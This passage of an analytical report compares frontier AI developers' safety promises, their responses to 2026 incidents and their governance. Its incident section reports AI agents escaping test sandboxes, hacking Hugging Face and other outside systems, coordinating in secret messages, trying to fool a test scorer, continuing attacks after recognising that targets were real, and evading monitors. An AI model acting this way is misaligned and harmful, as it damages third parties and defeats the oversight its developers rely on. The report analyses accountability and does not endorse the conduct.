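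The limits are narrow. Amodei did not know how the military had used Claude in the reported strike on a school, but he maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A developer that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to rely on the customer to respect the limits. The refusal also concerned what a customer may do with Claude, whereas a slowdown would restrict what Anthropic may build. Anthropic weakened its pause pledge in the same month that it defied the Pentagon.

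In the same statement, Amodei says Anthropic also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the decision fits the company's long-standing support for keeping advanced AI from China.

Anthropic's record on security is less impressive. Its framework required stronger protection for model weights once a model reached a certain level of capability. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic listed the change in its framework's revision history, and it may have judged the risk from those employees to be small. But protecting weights from the people who work with them is expensive and slows research,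 and customers would never notice the difference, so the change made the promise easier to keep.

Gallagher describes similar behaviour over California's Senate Bill 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate compliance document that defines tiers of risk and, by her account, attaches no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed promises remained in a voluntary policy. A company has legitimate reasons not to turn every aspiration into a legal duty, but it is telling that Anthropic promised less once someone else could enforce the promise.

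A promise that is hard to keep can also distort the measurements that trigger it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. Outsiders can't easily check that, and a developer that persuaded itself its model fell just short of a threshold would appear to have kept its word.

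### Google DeepMind

Google's known lapses concern paperwork and testing, both of which are cheap for a company of its size. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it would provide documentation when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, and sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

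The argument over "experimental" releases matters because a developer could use the label for any model it wanted to ship early. Google's delay was short and it published the card, so "partly kept" seems fair. Google could easily have published the test results on release day if it had finished testing by then. Releasing the model before testing was complete would have been a more serious lapse than publishing the card late.

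In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. The spokesperson added that Google had done further tests, which confirmed that it could launch Deep Think safely.

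Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous model. Her inference is plausible but unproven. The extra tests Google mentioned may have been adequate, but nobody outside the company could have known that at the time.

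### xAI

xAI has the clearest case of a developer breaking a numerical safety rule. In February 2025, the deadline set in Seoul, it published a draft framework made up largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months late. It included a limit on dishonesty: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict what it believes when it is under pressure to do so.

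One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a model that writes and runs code on its own arguably poses a greater risk of loss of control, the risk the limit was meant to address. xAI had finished the document only a week earlier and could have included an exception for coding models. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. That complies with the rule, but it is so close to the limit that it's unclear whether xAI made the model more honest in general or adjusted it until it passed.

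xAI also released its flagship Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and published a model card about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had done the expensive work and neglected the cheap part, which was to tell people the results. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly, an unusual step between rivals, though both had a commercial interest in xAI looking careless.

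None of these promises, except perhaps the MASK limit, would have required much sacrifice from xAI. Its record is therefore more worrying than if it had broken a single, more demanding promise. If a developer misses a deadline for a document, its rivals have little reason to expect that it would delay a model for their sake.

### Meta

Meta has made fewer testable promises than the three leading companies, and there is little evidence about those it has made. It met the Seoul deadline for a framework. Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, which could be costly restraint. His statement alone doesn't show how much the delay cost or whether a promise in Meta's framework required it. Companies also delay models that aren't good enough yet, and citing safety instead makes them look better.

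The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The best-known case involves Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook. In March 2025 Meta obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped her from promoting her memoir about the company, based on an agreement she had signed when she left. Meta called the book false and defamatory.

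She made the promise in that case, not Meta, and the book is mostly not about AI safety. The case is relevant for the same reason as OpenAI's exit agreements. OpenAI dropped its restriction after public criticism, while Meta went to arbitration to enforce one, and a current employee who knew of a broken safety promise would have reason to notice that.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral and Z.ai have not published the frameworks they promised, which counts against them because that promise was easy to keep. There is little else to judge them on, since neither has published thresholds that a model could cross or a rule that would require the company to hold a model back.

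Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute thinks the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the rules they operate under rather than their own initiative. The companies may comply carefully with those rules, but obeying a regulator is better evidence of constraint than of how a company would act without oversight. Alibaba's and DeepSeek's records of promises therefore give little basis for judging either company trustworthy or untrustworthy.

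The institute says Mistral's leaders play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Given that view, the company isn't being hypocritical when it promises little about those risks, but it is also unlikely to spend much to reduce them.

### The record side by side

The table includes costly acts that no specific promise required, because they are the best evidence of restraint. The costs are rough judgements.

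| Developer | Promise or stated limit | Cost of keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A fifth of its computing power for alignment research (2023) | High | Probably broken, mostly on the word of unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | Misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | Moderate | Disputed |
| OpenAI | Not releasing a model below its safety bar, GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Moderate | Kept |
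| Anthropic | Two limits on military use (2026) | High | Kept |
| Anthropic | Security standard for model weights (2025) | High | Partly kept, after Anthropic narrowed it |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Pause pledges | High | Weakened or withdrawn |
| Google DeepMind | Timely documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Low | Partly kept, about three weeks late |
| Google DeepMind | New evaluations for Deep Think (2026) | Low | Disputed |
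| xAI | Safety framework by February 2025 | Low | Partly kept, six months late |
| xAI | Timely documentation for Grok 4 (2025) | Low | Partly kept, about six weeks late |
| xAI | No deployment above 50% on MASK (2025) | Moderate | Broken, though xAI says the limit didn't apply |
| Meta | Safety framework by February 2025 | Low | Kept |
| Meta | Delay of a Muse model (2026) | Unknown | Too little detail to judge |
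| Mistral, Z.ai | Safety framework by February 2025 | Low | Broken |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No comparable promise | – | Nothing to judge |

Counting broken promises would be a poor way to compare the companies, because those that promise more have more to break. Suppose one developer makes ten promises and has a 90% chance of keeping each, while another makes one promise and has a 60% chance of keeping it. The first has about a 35% chance of breaking none, compared with 60% for the second, even though the first is much more likely to keep any given promise. Developers could also score well by promising nothing, or by wording their promises so loosely that nobody could show a breach.

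The two clearest examples of restraint, Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's cancellation, were highly public and may both have partly served the companies' commercial interests. A better test would be an expensive promise whose breach customers would never notice, such as protecting model weights from a developer's own staff or giving a research team the chips it was promised. The table has one example of each, and in neither case did the developer keep its original promise.

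## How did each developer act when its AI agents broke into outside systems?

In 2026, several developers had much the same failure within months of one another. During tests, their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by running programs) reached the internet and broke into unrelated systems. These incidents allow a more direct comparison than promises and ratings, which mostly compare companies that faced different tests at different times.

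The largest case involved Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to see their full ability. Agents got out, broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and downloaded private code and some internal data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

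Anthropic's incidents were smaller. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, and they broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of one organisation's data. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and Meta and Google acknowledged cases of their own.

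| Event (2026) | Date | When the company knew | Who made it public | Delay | Outside investigators | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing the culprit; OpenAI on 21 July | 8 days after the attack ended, 1 day after OpenAI knew | METR and Redwood Research | Training pause, closer monitoring of tests |
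| OpenAI agents access Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | 12 weeks after the event, 10 to 40 days after OpenAI knew | None known | Unclear |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic on 30 July | About 3 months after the earliest, 6 days after Anthropic knew | METR | Testing and training pauses, new rules for outside testers |
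| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Anthropic on 9 September | About 8 months after the event, 9 to 39 days after Anthropic knew | METR | Much wider search of old records |
| Meta models hack real systems in testing | Unclear | Unclear | Meta on 5 August | Unclear | None known | Unclear |
| Google test incident | May | Unclear | The press, then Google around 19 September | About 4 months after the event | None known | Unclear |

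### Who noticed

Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI did. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it published its disclosure on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's own systems prompted the investigation that traced the attack to its agents.

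OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call decided the test could continue (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, removed the access the agents had gained, and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

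OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly in how much blame it accepts. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the same sentence in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses "should have".

Anthropic did not notice the incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It began reviewing 141,006 old test runs on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic calls this a proactive review, which is fair in that no victim had complained. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic might not have looked for them that summer without OpenAI's disclosure.

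Both companies monitored tests less closely than training and internal use. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it didn't run them on the tests that led to the attack. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

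Both companies therefore had weak monitoring where they had deliberately removed other safeguards. OpenAI's lapse looks worse because its staff saw part of the problem and let the work continue. There is no sign that Anthropic ignored a similar warning, but so far the only source for this is Anthropic's own account.

### Who told the public

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after finding the connection. That was quick, but OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI system in its own investigation. Exposure was so likely that even a company that didn't care about candour would probably have come forward.

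OpenAI was less forthcoming about another incident. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites. According to a later Reuters story carried by The Business Times, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters made it public.

The Medicare case is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, shortly after the Reuters report on the wiki. It may have been responding to press attention, or its lawyers may have taken a few weeks to check what had happened. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI has argued there is no clear standard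 for reporting such incidents. That is a reasonable defence against having broken a rule, but a government would want to know promptly about an intrusion into its health system whether or not a standard required disclosure.

Anthropic publicly disclosed its first three incidents six days after finding them. This is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, because the victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything and it could have tried to stay silent. But it isn't strong evidence, since OpenAI's disclosure had already drawn attention to the whole industry and Anthropic had a smaller failure to admit than OpenAI, its main rival.

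Anthropic also pointed out that OpenAI's models had broken out of a sealed environment, whereas its own had used a connection that someone had left open. That difference is important, but Anthropic also described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay more in the test set-up than in the models' behaviour. A month later it said the incidents reflected two alignment problems as well. The models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The first post already contained some of the evidence for this, as one model had recognised in its written reasoning that a target was real and continued the attack. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its account, but the first version was too favourable to its own models.

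Anthropic's July review missed the fourth incident, from January. The company had relied on AI agents to find the relevant records, and discovered that they had missed many when it was assembling material for METR, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026). Anthropic blamed its haste to publish and admitted that it had trusted Claude's account of the search too readily. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Pressure to disclose quickly had led to an incomplete disclosure, and anyone drafting a rule with a short reporting deadline would have to account for that risk.

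Anthropic published this fourth case 9 to 39 days after finding it, and OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare case 10 to 40 days after finding it. The ranges are wide because only the month of each discovery is known, but they are nearly the same, so it would be unfair to treat one delay as concealment and the other as diligence.

Anthropic was not always the one to report on its own models, either. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Muncaster also mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute. If true, this counts against Anthropic's openness to outside testing, though a company may have several reasons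 for withholding a model.

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Google confirmed a May incident only after the press had reported it. Neither company has given nearly as full an account as OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Who let investigators in

OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, on 29 July, eight days after it disclosed the incident. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist then spent six days at OpenAI, without payment from the company. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI twice invited them back when they found gaps in the data. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning and let them interview nine researchers in some depth. This level of cooperation suggests that OpenAI wanted more than good publicity.

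The terms still kept the investigators from examining the most awkward questions. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July and excluded both the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers as well. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

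Through no one's fault, the three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several of the model's errors and said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Anthropic offered METR broader terms, under which METR would see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and employees could freely share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides can extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Anthropic had also said in July that it was discussing access to the models themselves. But it was slower to start than OpenAI. It was in talks with METR on 30 July, still described the review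 as a plan on 31 August, and announced the engagement on 9 September, after METR had finished its work at OpenAI.

Which company was more open depends on whether speed or scope matters more. Both companies chose METR, whose independence some rivals dispute, and negotiated the terms themselves. A regulator with legal powers could have refused the 13 July cut-off date.

### What the companies stopped doing

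After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI says the work came at significant cost and delayed its research. This is plausible given how closely it competes with Anthropic, but OpenAI gives no figures.

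OpenAI also shut down the family of research models behind the attack. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with those models had stopped, but six days later OpenAI found another version still running. A company that loses track of one of its models a week after such an incident would have trouble proving to a rival that it had paused everything it promised to pause.

OpenAI's new rules address the decision that went wrong on 27 June. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning when they use tools in training or tests.

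Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review. It restarted its internal tests fairly soon and resumed external ones once its testing partners had adopted new practices, including checking that the sandbox is sealed, telling the model what it must not touch, and watching the test as it runs. Anthropic also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August.

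Anthropic says it had also taken precautions before the summer that slowed its own work. In February it threw away three days of training on one model after finding signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of the tasks. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These decisions are better evidence of intention than a pause that follows a scandal, because no public failure had forced them. But this is Anthropic's own account, written when it had strong reason to show that it had been careful.

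Anthropic also suspects that this earlier work prevented worse incidents. To test the idea, it trained a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat at. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tried to evade monitoring, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. The experiment supports the view that rewarding cheating in training makes a model more dangerous. It doesn't show that Anthropic's training rewarded cheating less than OpenAI's did, because it compared only Anthropic's models.

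These pauses don't show whether a developer would hold back for a rival's sake, because a purely self-interested developer might well have stopped for a few weeks too. Both companies had just found that they couldn't contain their own systems, and another break-in would have led to lawsuits and lost customers.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose financial penalties, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has yet tested the allegations.

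California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It says OpenAI admitted this to the attorney general's office, and that the number is higher than any the company has disclosed publicly (KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)). The state also alleges unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, a description that would fit the Medicare case.

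The number is hard to interpret because losing control of an agent in a test could mean anything from a brief, harmless connection to the internet to an attack on the scale of the one on Hugging Face. California describes all these cases as cyber incidents, but it has an interest in counting broadly. It also says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about them, so the state may not know how serious most of them were.

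California also claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages, and that it discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. The state accuses the company of assuring the public that its tests were under strict control while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. If a court finds these claims true, OpenAI's detailed public reports would look more like an attempt to control the story than like candour.

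OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its notices to affected organisations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. In the statement that news outlets quoted, he did not dispute the number 80.

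Pusateri is right that the problem is common. But Bonta didn't look only at OpenAI; he had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack was also the largest known incident, and a prosecutor would naturally start there. Nobody outside the companies can say how many times Anthropic, Google or Meta would have to report losing control if they had to count the same way.

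### Which differences hold up

Incident counts are a poor way to compare developers because those that search harder find more. If one developer detects eight of its ten incidents and another detects four of its twenty, the second appears to have half as many incidents when it actually has twice as many. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it went back to its records, and it would look better now if it had stopped looking in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, broke out of tests or faked results.

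The same caution applies to xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers, none of which appears in the table. The Canadian developer Cohere said in October that an Alibaba model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Cohere competes with Alibaba, but its claim suggests that outsiders may find such behaviour where a developer has reported none.

Anthropic's four incidents are also closer to one mistake than to four independent failures, because they all happened in tests run with the same contractor, Irregular, and stemmed from internet access that should have been closed. When a contractor works for several developers, a single error can also make all of them look careless. Anthropic still shares the blame, since it chose Irregular and could have checked the environment itself. It accepts this and says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were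 its own.

The dates of discovery come mostly from the companies. OpenAI's are partly corroborated, because Hugging Face published on 16 July and the two companies compared evidence on 20 July. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike also helped validate OpenAI's findings, though OpenAI's technical report describes it as one of the experts retained to assist outside lawyers. The dates also depend on what counts as a company knowing something. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but one of its teams had known since May that agents were getting onto the internet.

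Even with these doubts, the clearest difference between the developers is how serious their failures were. OpenAI's models got past the barriers around them, and the company had missed several warnings. OpenAI concedes both points in its own reports, so the finding doesn't depend on claims by a rival or a prosecutor. This difference in competence would have made OpenAI the riskier partner that summer even if its intentions were as good as anyone's.

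The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, described their failures at length and let outsiders examine them, while Meta and Google offered little. This difference also holds up, since anyone can see what a company has published. It may be partly because Meta's and Google's incidents were minor, but nobody can check that without a fuller account.

The case for ranking Anthropic above OpenAI on candour is weaker. It rests mainly on the German-language wiki, which OpenAI kept quiet about until Reuters published, and on Anthropic's decision to disclose break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed. Legal advice may have shaped both choices. If California proves that OpenAI withheld dozens of incidents from the public and then obstructed the state's inquiry, the gap between the two companies will be much wider.

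## Do the differences come from leaders, incentives or company rules?

A rival that judged OpenAI the riskier partner in the summer of 2026 would also want to know why. If the cause was Sam Altman, a new chief executive might fix the problem. If it was commercial pressure, his successor would face it too, as would Amodei at Anthropic. If it was that nobody at OpenAI could overrule its leaders, new company rules might help regardless of who was in charge.

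### The case for character

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the people who develop AI, and the societies that govern them, determine most of its risk. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. In his view, the risk of criminals misusing a model depends on the safeguards its developer builds. The risk of people losing control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong.

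Several developers exist because their founders believed something similar. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, has said he wanted a counterweight to Google because he thought its co-founder Larry Page was too relaxed about the dangers of AI. At the end of 2020, Amodei and other staff left OpenAI to start Anthropic. "We didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously," he told the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023.

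Amodei called the years since the split almost a "side-by-side experiment". He said Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out. He also said it had funded research into how models work internally for about four years, although the research had no commercial value. Both choices had some commercial cost for Anthropic, and other leaders could have chosen differently.

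The comparison is a poor test of leaders' influence, though, because more than the leaders differed. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can understand and control (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). If he is right, some of Anthropic's caution is simply good business, and a company that depended more on consumers would have less reason to copy it.

The founding splits are also weak evidence that the founders are reliable. Each group distrusted the people it left or opposed and responded by creating another competitor. xAI, the newest of these companies, has the lowest safety rating of the American developers.

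Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company prompts the others to improve. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. But he concedes that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right, careful leaders at one company can increase the pressure on all the others.

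### The case for incentives

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that the character of a company's leaders matters much less than the company's need for money. As Gallagher summarises it, a developer needs billions of dollars to stay at the frontier, and the investors and computing providers who supply it won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. A company whose leaders care deeply about safety therefore has to behave much like one whose leaders don't, or lose the resources it needs to compete. Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety frameworks once these became inconvenient.

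Nineteen months later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Kaplan is one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, who left OpenAI because they wanted to build AI more carefully. If leaders' character decided everything, he would probably have kept the pledge longer than most.

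The sums at stake have since grown much larger. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Each co-founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees together hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Even if that total includes the founders' shares, the average for everyone else is about $17 million.

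If delaying a model for safety reasons cut the share price by 5%, each founder would lose at least $1 billion on paper. The founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), so they would personally bear only about a fifth of the loss. But the rest would come out of donations to causes they care about, and a founder could sincerely believe that shipping the model would do more good than delaying it.

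Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that the share price would react to safety decisions that hurt profits, which would give investors a reason to press the company. NDTV Profit puts Anthropic's liabilities for cloud computing at $750 billion, which also makes it hard for the company to let its revenue stall.

Critics of Amodei can therefore accept that he means well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI had announced a confidential filing for a share sale in June. By contrast with Amodei's company, OpenAI then delayed, and Altman said in September that it had put the plan off. Companies postpone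 share sales for many reasons, so the delay doesn't prove that OpenAI is more cautious, but it does show that a company with enormous costs can still decline to sell shares at the first opportunity.

A share sale can also relieve investor pressure. A private company that needs more money has to satisfy the investors in its next funding round. Anthropic has now raised a large sum at once, and its public shareholders can't outvote the founders.

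### Who can overrule whom

A third explanation is that the developers have different company rules. A board that can overrule the chief executive might make a leader who is uninterested in safety behave carefully, or stop a well-meaning one from giving in to investors.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who decides on a release | Who could overrule that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses three and the founders effectively choose three; the seventh needs the agreement of both sides | Not clear from the prospectus | The board |
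| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The chief executive or a delegate | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Google's founders, through their votes at Alphabet | Executives | No independent body identified |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his votes | Executives | No independent body identified |
| xAI | Musk, through his votes at SpaceX | No published procedure ties the decision to safety thresholds | No independent body identified |

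Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, a clear majority. But for one of those four, the trust nominates a candidate and needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an edited version of an Associated Press report. The founders are expected to control the committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, already sits on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

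If the trust and the founders came into conflict, each side would have three directors it had chosen alone, and neither could replace the seventh without the other's agreement. The trust could stop the founders from taking over the board, but it might not be able to force a decision on them. It also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, because it acts only through the directors it elects.

The founders can also dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approves. Tallarita imagines founders and employees joining forces to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back an advanced model for a few months. Any one founder could block the dissolution by refusing, but that may not be a strong safeguard in a group that has stayed united for more than five years.

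The trustees may never hear about an ordinary release decision in time to object. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement to refer a potentially dangerous release to the board. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told The Verge the trustees also have no authority over day-to-day decisions. A former employee told The Verge that the trust had no meaningful power. That goes too far, because the trust can replace directors, but an overseer with only that power will usually act too late to stop a particular model.

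The formal power to halt a release is clearer at OpenAI, because it belongs to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Below that committee, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates makes the decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override the advisory group.

The committee's independence depends on who sits on it. Zico Kolter, who chairs it, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, doubts that the many directors who sit on both boards can ignore the potential profits. She also points out that outsiders struggle to judge OpenAI's governance because the law requires it to publish so little.

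The other three companies have fewer internal checks to describe. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment over executives' objections. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of a safety threshold to the decision to release a model. Zuckerberg and Musk hold voting control of their companies, so a director who blocked either of them could expect to lose their seat.

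Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors have to balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, contrasts this with Twitter, whose directors had a duty to accept Musk's high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have had grounds to refuse, but they could also have accepted, since they have wide discretion in deciding what counts as a public benefit.

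The rules therefore still depend on people's character. Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and Anthropic's founders helped choose the first ones.

### Staff who leave and staff who speak

Employees can also constrain a developer, because it can't train models without them. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and did so on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. But after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that the board fired him because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety.

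The revolt showed that staff can overturn a decision the board is legally entitled to make. They might use that power to stop a dangerous project, but in 2023 they used it to bring back a chief executive. Staff who own billions of dollars in shares may be less willing to support a costly delay, but those who have sold some of their shares can more easily afford to resign on principle.

Resignations also change who remains at a company. Leaving can be a strong protest, but it removes the critics the company may need most. Anthropic's founders had concerns about OpenAI when they left, so the people who stayed were presumably less worried on average.

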